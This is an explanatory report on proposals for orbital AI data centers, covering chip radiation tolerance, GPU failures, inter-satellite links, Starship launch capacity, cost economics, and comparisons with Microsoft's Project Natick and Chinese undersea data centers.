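Radiation harms chips in two ways. A single fast particle can flip a bit, changing a 0 to a 1 in memory or during a calculation. Over years, particles also trap electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, until some transistors no longer switch properly. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads. Manufacturers sell radiation-hardened chips for spacecraft, but van Berkel rejected them for cost-effective AI, noting that they are several generations behind.

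To test radiation tolerance for Project Suncatcher, Google fired a beam of protons at its Trillium AI chips while the chips ran AI models and memory tests (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*). In the proposed orbit, at about 650 kilometers, a chip behind 10 millimeters of aluminum would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 in five years. The chip's memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rads. Everything else still worked at 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested and 20 times the expected five-year dose.

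Bit errors were more common. The last column below scales Google's results to a satellite with 72 chips, the number of GPUs in Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy, assuming those GPUs are about as sensitive as Google's chip.

| Fault | Average dose per fault | One chip in orbit | 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 17 rads | 9 a year | Almost 2 a day |
| Memory error too large to correct | 44 rads | 3 a year | 1 every day and a half |
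| Crash | 5,000 rads | 1 in 33 years | 2 a year |

These rates are tolerable for inference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip giving one answer a second would make an unnoticed error in about one in three million answers. If a request fails outright, the software can repeat it. In training, an unnoticed error can spread through the shared model, a problem they left to further study. The host server's processor and memory would each crash about once every three years.

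The beam delivered five years' worth of radiation in one minute to six hours, and only one chip received as much as 15,000 rads. The test could not show how years of radiation, vacuum and heat act together. Even so, the results make slow radiation damage look manageable at this altitude. The shielding weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so a box around a compact rack would add perhaps 100 kilograms.

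Radiation is stronger in higher orbits. Bargatin and colleagues chose an altitude of about 1,600 kilometers to stay out of the Earth's shadow all year, and they expect their chips to receive 1,000 rads a year there, even behind 20 millimeters of water and aluminum. They point to NASA studies in which ordinary GPUs survived 6,000 rads with no permanent failures, but after only two years their chips would reach the dose at which Google's memory began behaving irregularly. SpaceX's license allows orbits only up to 1,002 kilometers, which keeps its satellites below the worst of this radiation.

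### One Nvidia H100 in orbit

In November 2025, a SpaceX rocket launched Starcloud's 60-kilogram satellite, Starcloud-1, carrying an Nvidia H100 data-center GPU. According to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, the main goal was to find out whether such a chip could work reliably in vacuum and radiation, and through repeated heating and cooling.

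According to Starcloud, the satellite trained NanoGPT, a small language model, in December and ran a version of Google's Gemini. The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation* reported that NanoGPT was trained on the complete works of Shakespeare, and that the company had since begun its first commercial work, processing Capella Space's satellite radar images in orbit. It also reported that a second GPU on board, an Nvidia A6000, failed during the launch.

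The AI results that Starcloud has given dates for come from about a month after launch, though the radar work suggests that the satellite kept computing for longer. SatNOGS, a network of amateur radio stations, was still receiving the satellite's signals in 2026, but that does not show that the GPU was still working. The flight therefore showed that an H100 can survive a launch and do useful work in orbit, but not that it can last five years. It also did not test AI1's cooling, since an H100 draws at most about 700 watts, less than 1% of AI1's average load. Two GPUs are too small a sample to estimate a failure rate, but the loss of one makes launch vibration a real concern for a satellite with 72.

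### When a chip dies

Replacing a dead processor in orbit would take a spacecraft that can reach the satellite, open it and fit a new part. Without such repairs, a satellite loses capacity every year, although Musk's merger memo promised computing in orbit with "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs".

Faults often interrupt training on large AI clusters. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused about half of them, a rate equivalent to roughly 9% of the GPUs failing per year. Many of those GPUs probably worked again after a restart, so the rate of permanent failures is lower.

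If 3% of a satellite's GPUs fail permanently each year, 14% will have failed after five years, and SpaceX would have to launch about 84 GPUs to have 72 still working. At 9% a year, 38% will have failed, and it would have to launch about 115. SpaceX's plan to test hardware heavily before launch should lower the failure rate by weeding out the weakest chips, while vibration and radiation raise it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call spare hardware the simplest solution. The alternative is to let each satellite lose computing capacity and launch more satellites.

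Losing a whole satellite is easier to plan for. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) considers a cluster of ten 100-kilowatt satellites that loses one satellite every five years. The cluster loses about 1% of its yearly output if a replacement takes 180 days to arrive from Earth, but about 0.005% if a spare already in orbit can start within a day. For large fleets, he suggests keeping 5% to 10% in reserve.

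Turyshev would also have robots replace standard parts. Each megawatt would need about 400 operations a year, around 70 of them for failures or worn-out parts and the rest for planned upgrades. His failure rates, including a 12% yearly chance that a five-kilowatt block of processors fails, are design assumptions rather than measurements.

The spare parts and supplies for repairs would weigh 5.3 to 9 tons per megawatt each year. If SpaceX can build AI1 satellites as light as it says, at about 14 tons per megawatt, replacing all of them every five years would take less than 3 tons per megawatt each year. Replacement would then need less launch mass than repair, though it would also discard working chips. Turyshev's satellites are heavier, at 50 to 75 tons per megawatt, so repairing them would take less launch mass than replacing them.

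### Lasers instead of cables

Van Berkel compared a one-gigawatt data center on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each with about as much computing power as one rack. He measured each network by its bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that can pass between one half of the machines and the other.

| | Data center on the ground | Satellites in a cube | Satellites in a flat sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
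| Bandwidth between halves, terabytes per second | 28,800 | 10 | 2.25 |
| Delay across the network, microseconds | 4 | 600 | 1,800 |

The satellites fall so far behind because each has only four or six lasers, running at Starlink's 100 gigabits per second, while a rack on the ground has 72 links, each eight times as fast. Training a trillion-parameter model takes about 500,000 calculations for every byte that crosses the middle of the network. At that ratio, the cube of satellites would train about 400 times more slowly than the ground data center, and the flat sheet about 1,800 times more slowly. Van Berkel called his model crude and doubted that training the largest models in orbit could be worthwhile even within ten years.

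Google's close formations would allow much faster links than long ones like Starlink's, because a laser beam spreads as it travels and the power reaching the receiver falls with the square of the distance. In Google's illustrative formation, 81 satellites fly within a kilometer of a central one, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated that the kind of optical equipment used in data centers could carry 10 terabits per second over each link at these distances. They have sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a short gap on a laboratory bench.

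Links of 10 terabits would cut the cube's disadvantage from a factor of 400 to about four, though van Berkel expects the longer delays to add to that disadvantage. Some training runs on Earth reduce the traffic itself by sharing results less often, so van Berkel is too pessimistic in seeing no obvious way to do this. *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters* (2026) deals with the layout, which van Berkel had assumed to be a simple grid. It assigns satellites the roles of a data center's network switches, within a cluster that rotates like a rigid object. Nobody has flown a cluster like this, and SpaceX's application describes broad shells of satellites instead of tight formations.

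Running inference on single satellites avoids the problem, and van Berkel found it promising. Bargatin and colleagues expect two megawatts of inference to exchange about 20 gigabits per second with users. At that rate, one AI1 satellite would exchange 1.2 gigabits per second, just over 1% of what a single Starlink laser carries. A million would need 1,200 terabits per second, the full planned capacity of about 1,200 Starlink V3 satellites.

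## Can SpaceX launch enough satellites, and at what cost?

SpaceX wants to launch 100 gigawatts of new orbital computing every year. In its June prospectus, it said this would take about one million metric tons of satellites and "thousands of launches per year", if each ton carried more than 100 kilowatts of computing. The current version of Starship is designed to carry 100 tons, so launching a million tons a year would take 10,000 flights, or one every 53 minutes. There have been fewer than 300 orbital launches worldwide so far in 2026.

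SpaceX launched about 2,200 tons in 2025 and would have to launch roughly 450 times as much each year to reach the goal. By the end of March 2026, it had put a total of about 7,400 tons into orbit, less than three days' worth at the planned rate.

The number of flights depends on how much each rocket carries and how much computing fits in a ton. SpaceX hopes later versions of Starship will carry 200 tons, but its AI1 satellite supplies only about 70 kilowatts per ton.

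| Computing per ton | Flights a year at 100 tons | Flights a year at 200 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kW, SpaceX's goal | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 70 kW, AI1 | 14,300 | 7,100 |

Actual payloads may be smaller than SpaceX's figures, which it defines as theoretical capacities from computer simulations. Rockets also carry less to the near-polar orbits that SpaceX wants for constant sunlight, because they don't get the push from the Earth's rotation that eastward launches do.

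### Fifteen test flights

Starship has flown 15 times since 2023. Rochefort (2026) noted in *Le projet géant d'Elon Musk* that it has never flown more than five times in one year. The four flights of 2026 went much better than most of the earlier ones.

| Flight | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | May 22 | Released mock satellites; the booster broke apart over the Gulf of Mexico |
| 13 | July 24 | Released 20 Starlink satellites on a suborbital path; the ship survived its splashdown |
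| 14 | September 28 | Reached orbit for the first time and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites |
| 15 | November 13–14 | Released 26 more V3 satellites; the launch tower caught the returning ship |

Starship has two stages. The booster falls back after a few minutes, while the upper stage, usually called the ship, goes on to orbit. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Starship Deploys Mock Satellites in Successful Test* (2026) called Flight 12 a successful but incomplete debut for the new version. DW reported that on Flight 13, the satellites briefly contacted the Starlink network before burning up as planned.

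Starship Flight 15 matters most for the cost of orbital computing. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reported that the ship spent more than 20 hours in space, relit an engine to leave orbit and returned to its Texas launch tower, where two mechanical arms caught it. SpaceX had caught boosters this way three times and reused two of them, but had never caught a ship.

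SpaceX had meant to catch both stages on that flight. *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (Boyle, 2026) reported that the booster diverted to the sea after a fuel-system alarm and that SpaceX was still investigating the cause. SpaceX has therefore not yet recovered both stages from one flight, and it has not flown a ship twice. Engineers also have to find out how well the heat shield held up. If each ship needs weeks of repairs, SpaceX will need far more ships to keep the same schedule.

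The two orbital flights each carried 26 V3 satellites, less than half of the 60 that SpaceX expects to fit on one Starship. That is normal for a test, but it means SpaceX has not shown in flight that it can deliver 100 tons.

In June, SpaceX told investors that Starship would begin delivering payloads in the second half of 2026, and it did so in September. That showed the rocket could work, which some critics had doubted. It is still unclear how often Starship can fly and how much each flight will cost.

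### Where would 10,000 flights take off?

| Site | Starship launches a year | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | 25 | FAA approval in place |
| Launch Complex 39A, Florida | 44 | Environmental review complete; needs an FAA license |
| Space Launch Complex 37, Florida | 76 | Air Force clearance; FAA license application pending |
| Starbase, Texas, expanded | 100, later 456 | FAA review just begun |
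| Pecan Island, Louisiana | Thousands | First launch in 2029 at the earliest |

The first three rows add up to 145 launches a year, although SpaceX still has paperwork to finish in Florida. The 25 for Texas come from the FAA's notices page, *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*. The 44 for the first Florida pad come from Bergin's (2026) *FAA advances approval for up to 44 Starship launches from 39A*, which describes the pad's review. Launches there require a new or modified license, according to the FAA's *SpaceX Starship-Super Heavy Project at Kennedy Space Center Launch Complex 39A*. The 76 for the second pad appear in SpaceX's license application, according to Bower's (2026) *Proposal*.

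At 100 tons each, 145 flights could carry 14,500 tons a year. That is nearly seven times what SpaceX launched in 2025, but only enough for about one gigawatt of AI1 satellites, 1% of the goal. SpaceX also needs Starship for Starlink V3, and NASA is counting on it to land astronauts on the Moon as early as 2028.

SpaceX has asked the FAA to allow up to 456 launches and 912 landings a year in Texas, and the public can comment until December 7. Launches from the two Florida pads would bring the total to 576 a year, enough to carry about four gigawatts of AI1 satellites. All 456 Texas launches would take place from Monday to Friday, so nearby residents could expect almost two on a typical weekday.

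SpaceX is looking to Louisiana for the remaining 9,400 or so flights. The state's announcement, Opportunity Louisiana's *SpaceX Launches New Era of Commercial Spaceflight with $100 Billion Louisiana Campus*, describes a spaceport designed for thousands of launches a year. According to Engadget's *SpaceX is building a $100 billion 'Starbase' launch site in Louisiana*, SpaceX chose the location because rockets can fly south from there toward polar orbits and because the region produces the natural gas that SpaceX makes into Starship's methane fuel. Hong (2026), in *SpaceX says it’s building its largest spaceport yet, committing $100 billion*, reported that construction would start in 2027 and that Musk wanted more than 30 Starship flights a day, or about 11,000 a year.

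According to eWeek's *SpaceX’s $100 Billion Starbase Louisiana Plans 10 Launchpads, Fuel Production, and More*, the site will have ten pads. Handling 9,400 flights a year there would require each pad to launch a Starship about every nine hours. In 2025, SpaceX flew 170 missions from four main pads, or roughly one every nine days from each.

SpaceX would also need about 200 ships to make 10,000 flights a year, assuming each ship spends a day in orbit and six on the ground and so could make about 50 flights a year. OKDIARIO's *SpaceX’s Gigabay was shown up close* reported that SpaceX was building a factory meant to produce 1,000 Starships a year. At that output, each ship would need to fly only ten times before SpaceX retired it. Building enough rockets may therefore be easier than finding enough places and times to launch them.

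SpaceX has scaled up a rocket before, but it took 15 years. The Falcon 9 first flew in 2010 and flew 165 times in 2025. Even if Starship grew from four flights this year to 165 a year within five years, SpaceX would still need 60 times as many flights to reach its goal.

### Replacing 550 satellites a day

A satellite in low orbit lasts about five years. To keep one million of them working, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year, or about 550 every day, even after finishing the constellation. AI1 satellites weigh a little under two tons each, so the replacements alone would fill about nine Starships a day, or 3,400 a year.

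The same arithmetic gives the size of constellation that a given launch rate can support. If SpaceX used all 145 flights in the table's first three rows for AI1 satellites, it could launch about 8,500 a year. After five years, the oldest satellites would fail as fast as SpaceX launched new ones, and the constellation would level off at roughly 42,000 satellites and five gigawatts. With 576 flights a year, it would level off at about 170,000 satellites and 20 gigawatts.

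Five gigawatts would still be a very large business, with about five times the computing capacity SpaceX had on the ground this spring, but it would be 4% of the constellation the FCC has licensed.

Meeting the goal of 100 gigawatts a year would take about 830,000 AI1 satellites a year, so SpaceX would use up that license's allowance of one million in about 14 months. It would then need permission for several million more, or satellites with much more power each.

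### Satellites, solar panels and chips

SpaceX launched roughly 3,000 Starlink satellites in 2025. Just to maintain the full constellation, it would have to build about 200,000 AI satellites a year, nearly 70 times as many. The company told investors that it expected to be the first to make satellites on the scale of the car industry. Large carmakers build millions of vehicles a year, so that volume is plausible for a factory, but the satellites would be harder to make than cars because each would have to unfold a solar array 70 meters across and work for five years without repairs.

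The best evidence that SpaceX can mass-produce space hardware is the Starlink terminal, the dish that customers install at home. SpaceX makes about 200,000 a week and says it has cut their production cost significantly over five years. The dishes contain antennas that used to be expensive military technology. But they are much smaller and simpler than satellites, and customers can return faulty ones.

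Solar panels should be the easier part of the supply chain to expand. SpaceX would need about 125 gigawatts of panels to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, because AI1's array can generate more power than the satellite uses on average. Factories, mostly in China, can already make more than 1,000 gigawatts of ordinary panels a year. Musk said in January that SpaceX and Tesla would each try to build 100 gigawatts of yearly solar manufacturing in the United States. The satellites' panels would have to be much lighter than glass-covered rooftop panels and survive radiation and constant heating and cooling.

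Chips are a harder limit. With 72 GPUs in each satellite, replacing 200,000 satellites a year would take 14.4 million GPUs. The roughly 325,000 GPUs that Anthropic first rented from SpaceX would cover eight days of those replacements. For 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would need 60 million GPUs.

SpaceX's answer is Terafab, the chip-making project it announced with Tesla in March 2026. Intel joined in April and is expected to contribute its experience in designing, making and packaging chips. The long-term aim is to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year, ten times what the orbital goal requires. This is partly why SpaceX links terawatt-scale computing to its plans for the Moon.

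Terafab is still mostly a plan. SpaceX and Tesla have agreed on what the prospectus calls a general framework, and they must negotiate each project's timetable, milestones and spending separately. A new factory for advanced chips usually takes three years or more to build, and longer to reach full output. SpaceX will almost certainly depend on Nvidia for its first several years of satellites and compete with every other AI company for the same chips.

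The chips would also cost more than everything else SpaceX does. SpaceX has spent roughly $20 billion per gigawatt on its ground data centers. About $17 billion of that probably went to chips and related equipment, since construction at Colossus II cost only $2.7 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the chips for 24 gigawatts of replacement satellites a year would cost about $400 billion, and those for 100 gigawatts would cost $1.7 trillion. The chips for one gigawatt of satellites a year, which 145 flights could carry, would cost $17 billion. SpaceX spent nearly that much on AI in the third quarter.

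### When does free sunlight pay for the rocket?

The cost of launching each kilowatt depends on the satellite's specific power, in watts per kilogram, and on the launch price per kilogram.

launch cost per kilowatt = 1,000 × price per kilogram ÷ specific power

A launched satellite needs no electricity from the grid, so the simplest test is whether the electricity it saves is worth more than its launch. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a fairly low price for American industry, running one kilowatt of computers for five years (about 43,800 hours) costs about $2,630. A satellite with a specific power of 100 watts per kilogram needs ten kilograms for each kilowatt, so the saved electricity covers the launch only if the launch price is below $263 per kilogram. If the satellite weighs more per kilowatt, the launch price must be even lower.

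| Satellite design | Watts per kilogram | Launch price that saved electricity would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Turyshev's repairable satellites | 13–20 | $35–$53 per kg |
| SpaceX's AI1 | 70 | $184 per kg |
| SpaceX's goal | 100 | $263 per kg |
| Gaalema and colleagues' integrated panels | 107 | $280 per kg |

If electricity cost 12 cents, all these prices would double. They would also double if the satellites lasted ten years.

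SpaceX cites NASA figures for launch costs of $18,500 per kilogram for the historical average, $2,700 for the first Falcon 9 and $1,400 for Falcon Heavy. It wants Starship to cut the historical average by at least 99%, to $185 or less. At $185, which happens to be almost exactly the break-even price for AI1, each satellite would save about enough electricity to pay for its own launch, but nothing would be left to pay for the satellite itself.

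The plan makes no economic sense without Starship. At Falcon Heavy's price of $1,400 per kilogram, launching AI1 would cost about $20,000 per kilowatt, as much as SpaceX has spent per kilowatt on entire data centers, including chips.

A Starship flight carrying 100 tons would cost $18.5 million at $185 per kilogram. By outside estimates, building a complete Starship costs very roughly $100 million, and the fuel costs about $1 million per flight. If SpaceX used each rocket only once, a launch would cost about $1,000 per kilogram. If both stages flew ten times, the rocket and fuel would cost about $110 per kilogram, plus the cost of staff, repairs and launch pads. SpaceX has flown one Falcon 9 booster 34 times, so ten flights is a modest target for Starship's booster. Nobody knows yet whether the upper stage, which has to survive reentry from orbit, can fly that many times.

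Published prices are also a poor guide to what SpaceX pays, because it launches its own satellites at cost. The prospectus says more frequent reuse has reduced the company's internal launch costs, but gives no figure.

### The satellite costs more than the ride

Besides saving electricity, a satellite replaces the data center building, including its cooling equipment and backup power. Construction costs $12,300 per kilowatt, according to the industry benchmark that SpaceX cited in March. But a building can last 15 years or more and hold three generations of chips, so a satellite that works for five years replaces only about a third of a building.

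The table below adds up what a satellite saves over five years compared with a data center on the ground, then subtracts the cost of launching AI1, which is about $2,640 per kilowatt at $185 per kilogram. The remainder is the most SpaceX could spend building the satellite, not counting its chips, before it cost more than the data center on the ground.

| What the satellite replaces | Saving per kilowatt | Left to build the satellite |
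|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $2,630 | Nothing |
| Electricity and a third of a building | $6,730 | $4,090 |
| Electricity and a whole building | $14,930 | $12,290 |

Gaalema and colleagues roughly estimate that silicon panels cost $10 to $30 per watt. At that price, AI1's array alone would cost $12,500 to $37,500 per kilowatt of sustained computing. Even the low end exceeds the largest budget in the table, and it excludes radiators, pumps, lasers, engines and assembly.

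This is the main economic obstacle to Starmind, and cheaper rockets would not remove it. Even if launches were free, the middle row would leave only $6,730 for the satellite, about half the cost of the cheapest array. SpaceX would have to bring the price of space panels down to perhaps $1 or $2 per watt. That is physically possible, since panels for use on the ground cost well under 50 cents per watt, but no company has sold space panels at anything like that price.

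SpaceX's ability to build cheaply on the ground also weakens its case for orbit. At $2.7 million per megawatt, avoiding a third of a building's cost saves only $900 per kilowatt. Adding electricity brings the saving to about $3,500 per kilowatt, which leaves less than $900 for the satellite. SpaceX therefore has less reason to want computers in orbit than a company that pays the industry benchmark or cannot get a site at all.

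### Why published estimates disagree

Cost estimates for orbital data centers range from 95% less than data centers on the ground to about three times as much. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate leaves out.

| Estimate | What it counts | Result | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud's white paper, 2024 | Launch, solar array and shielding | 95% cheaper than the ground | Solar panels at 5 cents per watt |
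| Google's Suncatcher paper, 2025 | Launch only | Similar to the ground cost of power | Launches at $200 per kg by the mid-2030s |
| Andrew McCalip's calculator | Satellites and launch, without chips | Almost 3 times the ground cost | The cost of building satellites |
| Starcloud's chief executive, 2026 | The whole service | Competitive with the ground | Launches at $500 per kg and cheap satellites |

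In its white paper, *Why we should train AI in space*, Starcloud estimated that running a 40-megawatt data center for ten years would cost $167 million on the ground and $8.2 million in orbit. The ground figure includes $140 million for electricity at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The orbital figure consists of $5 million for a single launch, $2 million for the solar array and $1.2 million for radiation shielding. Starcloud left out the chips and assumed that the body of the satellite would cost about the same as a building.

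An array that supplies 40 megawatts for $2 million would cost 5 cents per watt, less than most panels cost on the ground. At $10 to $30 per watt, the array would cost $400 million to $1.2 billion, and the orbital data center would cost several times as much as the one on the ground. Assuming a single launch is also optimistic, since 40 megawatts of AI1 satellites would weigh about 570 tons and need six Starships. Starcloud's result is therefore of very little use for estimating what SpaceX could build this decade.

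Google's Suncatcher paper uses the mass and power of existing satellites to estimate launch cost per kilowatt, spread over each satellite's life. For a Starlink V2 Mini launched at $200 per kilogram, the result is about $810 per kilowatt per year, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. That falls within the paper's estimate of $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year for power at American data centers. The calculation is sound within its scope, but it compares the cost of launching a power supply with the cost of buying power, and it excludes the cost of the satellite itself.

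The researchers got to $200 by assuming that launch prices fall 20% each time the total mass SpaceX has launched doubles. To reach that price by about 2035, SpaceX would have to launch roughly 370,000 tons, or about 180 Starship flights a year carrying 200 tons each. That rate is close to the 145 launches a year already approved or in progress. But at 100 tons per flight, 145 launches a year would take about 25 years to carry the same mass. The price might fall faster than 20% per doubling, because reusing the ship saves money beyond what SpaceX gains from more practice with the old method.

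Andrew McCalip, an aerospace engineer, built an online calculator that includes the cost of the satellites. Its baseline result for one gigawatt in orbit was $42.4 billion, almost three times the cost on the ground. Visitors can change the inputs, and the result depends heavily on the price of satellites per watt. McCalip left out the cost of the chips because data centers need them both in orbit and on the ground.

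Leaving out the chips raises the ratio of orbital to ground costs but doesn't change the difference in dollars. Adding $17 billion of chips to both sides lowers the ratio from almost 3 to just under 2. With $35 billion, which Nvidia has given as its own share of a gigawatt data center, the ratio is about 1.5. Most independent estimates put the full cost of orbit at between about 1.5 and a little over 3 times the cost on the ground, and much of that range comes from whether they count the chips. The lower ratios are the relevant ones for a customer renting computers, because the rent has to cover everything, including the chips.

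Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, has since given a less extreme forecast. In March 2026 he said that a planned three-ton satellite with 200 kilowatts of power could compete with ground data centers whose electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, if launches cost about $500 per kilogram. That is 67 watts per kilogram, close to AI1's figure. At that price, launching the satellite would cost $7,500 per kilowatt, compared with about $2,200 for five years of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. For Johnston to be right, the satellite would have to either replace an expensive building and be very cheap to make, or last much longer than five years.

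### What a month's delay is worth

In its prospectus, SpaceX argues that launch prices will keep falling, that mass production will make satellites cheap, and that by putting new chips in orbit, it can switch them on sooner than rivals who are waiting for power. It does not claim that computing in orbit would be cheaper today.

The argument about speed is the strongest of these, because renting out computers sooner is worth far more than saving on electricity. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for roughly half a gigawatt of computers, or about $2.5 million per megawatt each month. Five years of electricity for the same megawatt costs $2.6 million. If using orbit let SpaceX rent out its computers a month earlier, the extra revenue would nearly equal the cost of five years of power. Starting a year earlier would bring in $30 million per megawatt, enough to pay for even an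 expensive satellite.

However, SpaceX can collect that premium only while computers are scarce and orbit is the faster option. On the ground, it got the first part of Colossus II running in 91 days, but it has not yet launched an AI satellite. Chips bound for orbit also need extra testing, a rocket and time to climb to their final altitude, a climb that often takes a Starlink satellite weeks. If an accident grounded Starship for three months, finished satellites would sit in storage, and SpaceX would lose $7.5 million in rent per megawatt at Anthropic's price.

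Waiting is especially expensive because AI chips lose value quickly. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, and each does more work per watt, so customers will pay less for older chips. A data center on the ground can install new chips in the same building and reuse its power and cooling, but in orbit SpaceX has to pay for new solar panels, radiators and another launch with every set of chips.

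Because its power is free, an old satellite can keep selling cheap computing for as long as it works, while a data center on the ground should switch off old chips once they earn less than their electricity costs. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, though, electricity for a megawatt costs about $44,000 a month, less than 2% of what Anthropic pays in rent. Rents would have to fall more than 98% before chips on the ground were no longer worth running, and by then most satellites built to last five years would have burned up.

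## Is Microsoft's undersea data center a fair comparison?

On April 1, 2026, the day the press reported SpaceX's confidential IPO filing, Reuters published Brock's *SpaceX's orbital data centers could face same hurdles*, which compared the million-satellite plan with Project Natick, Microsoft's attempt to put data centers on the seabed. The article reported that Microsoft dropped Natick even though it had met all its technical targets. Critics quoted in the article expected the same problems to be worse in orbit. The comparison holds up well on cost and customers but is much weaker on power, SpaceX's main reason for putting data centers in orbit.

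### Two trials on the seabed

The idea came from Sean James, a Microsoft data-center specialist who had served on a US Navy submarine and proposed it in a company paper in 2013. *Dunking the data center*, an article by project engineers Cutler and Fowers, recalled that colleagues were "a bit dubious". James argued that seawater would cut the cost of cooling, and that Microsoft could also save on construction and use renewable power more easily. Another reason to try it was that computers just offshore would respond faster to users near the coast, and about half the world's population lives within 200 kilometers of the sea.

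In August 2015, Microsoft lowered its first capsule into the Pacific about a kilometer off California, where it spent 105 days in about nine meters of water. The capsule weighed 38,000 pounds (17 tons) and had computing power comparable to that of 300 desktop PCs (Chansanchai, 2016, *Microsoft research project puts cloud in ocean for the first time*). According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Undersea Data Center*, nothing leaked or broke, and the team ran live work from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, on the seabed.

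For its second trial, Microsoft placed a full-size module called Northern Isles 36 meters underwater off Scotland's Orkney Islands on June 1, 2018. The French shipbuilder Naval Group made the steel cylinder, which was 12.2 meters long, about the size of a shipping container. Microsoft said it held 12 racks of standard Microsoft servers drawing 240 kilowatts, as much as the computers on two of SpaceX's AI1 satellites.

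The engineers filled the cylinder with dry nitrogen and sealed it. Construction Dive reported that for cooling they chose simple water radiators, which released heat into the sea, over high-pressure helium and other exotic coolants. A cable brought electricity from the Orkney grid, which ran on wind, solar, tidal and wave power. Microsoft raised the cylinder on July 9, 2020, after 25 months and eight days.

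### Six failures out of 855

Microsoft reported that the undersea servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. The trade publication DCD gave the counts behind that ratio in *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*.

| | Under the sea | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 855 | 135 |
| Failures | 6 | 8 |
| Share that failed | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| Share that failed per year, on average | 0.3% | 2.8% |

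These counts give a ratio of 8.4, so Microsoft's figure is right. If the undersea servers had failed at the land rate, about 51 would have broken instead of six. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, but its size is uncertain because only 14 servers failed in total. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3 to about 24.

Accounts of the trial give slightly different numbers of servers and failures. Microsoft's site lists 864 undersea servers, which barely changes the ratio. TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* reported eight undersea failures, probably a mix-up with the eight on land.

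The cause is less clear. Microsoft suggested two main reasons, that nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does and that nobody was there to bump the equipment while replacing something else. DCD added the steady temperature of the sea. The trial could not separate these effects, because the control group sat in an ordinary data center with air, people and changing temperatures. A third group, sealed in nitrogen on land, would have shown how much the sea contributed. Hackaday's *Underwater datacenter proves to be a success* (2020) pointed out that servers can be sealed in nitrogen without being put underwater.

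### Why Microsoft stopped

In 2020 Microsoft described undersea data centers as practical in every respect, including economically. Ben Cutler, who led Project Natick, said he had an economic model of how many servers an undersea data center could lose and still match one on land, and that Natick had lost considerably fewer.

Four years later, Noelle Walsh, the head of Microsoft's data-center operations, told DCD, "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world." She said the project had worked and that her team would use what it had learned elsewhere. She did not say why Microsoft had stopped, except that the company was now "more focused" in its research. Windows Central's *Microsoft waves goodbye to underwater data centers* (2024) also noted that Microsoft had explained little. Microsoft says Natick continues as a "research platform", and Microsoft Research's *Project Natick*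 page, revised in September 2026, still describes it in the present tense.

Two people with knowledge of the project, who spoke to Brock anonymously, gave the fullest explanation. They said customers had no interest in expanding it and preferred data centers on land, where upgrades were cheaper and faster. Building under the sea also cost more. Larger volumes might have lowered the cost, but only after an investment of tens of billions of dollars.

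Their account conflicts with Cutler's less than it seems to. Cutler was talking about the cost of losing servers, and a data center can keep that cost low but still be too expensive to build and install. The anonymous account also fits with Microsoft continuing to build on land afterward.

### The critics' argument

Five data center specialists told Brock that Natick was a warning for SpaceX. They argued that both projects rely on sealed modules that are expensive to deploy and impossible to expand, repair or upgrade. Roy Chua, founder of the research firm AvidThink, thought these problems would probably be worse in space. Chua also pointed to launch costs, the difficulty of cooling and the effect of the space environment on chips.

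Other analysts in the article raised objections that do not depend on Natick. Tim Farrar, who follows the satellite industry, questioned whether putting data centers in orbit made economic sense compared with building more capacity on the ground. Claude Rousseau of the consultancy Analysys Mason expected a niche business serving customers already in orbit, such as military satellites and space stations. The research firm MoffettNathanson estimated that a million satellites would cost trillions of dollars.

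### China kept building

Chinese companies made a different decision from Microsoft's. Highlander and its subsidiary HiCloud, also known as Hailanyun, sank a pilot module off Hainan in December 2022 and began a commercial site there in 2023. Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool* quotes Zhang Ning, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, as saying that HiCloud went from pilot to commercial projects in under 30 months, which Microsoft never tried to do.

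HiCloud opened its newest site, off Shanghai, in May 2026 with a state-owned construction company as partner. Ammon News' *World’s first wind-powered underwater datacentre starts operating in China* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian report, reports a capacity of 24 megawatts, 100 times Natick's. The site lies ten meters below the surface, more than ten kilometers offshore, and draws power from a nearby wind farm. Knapp's *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source* (2026) reports that it has 2,000 servers.

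The Chinese government reports that the site uses over a fifth less electricity than a data center on land, and HiCloud had earlier promised a reduction of at least 30%. Both figures are plausible. Highlander claimed that its Hainan design was 40 to 60 times as energy-efficient as a typical data center on land, and the University of St. Thomas repeated the claim. That figure is implausible because servers use most of a data center's electricity, whether on land or underwater, so better cooling cannot reduce the total that much.

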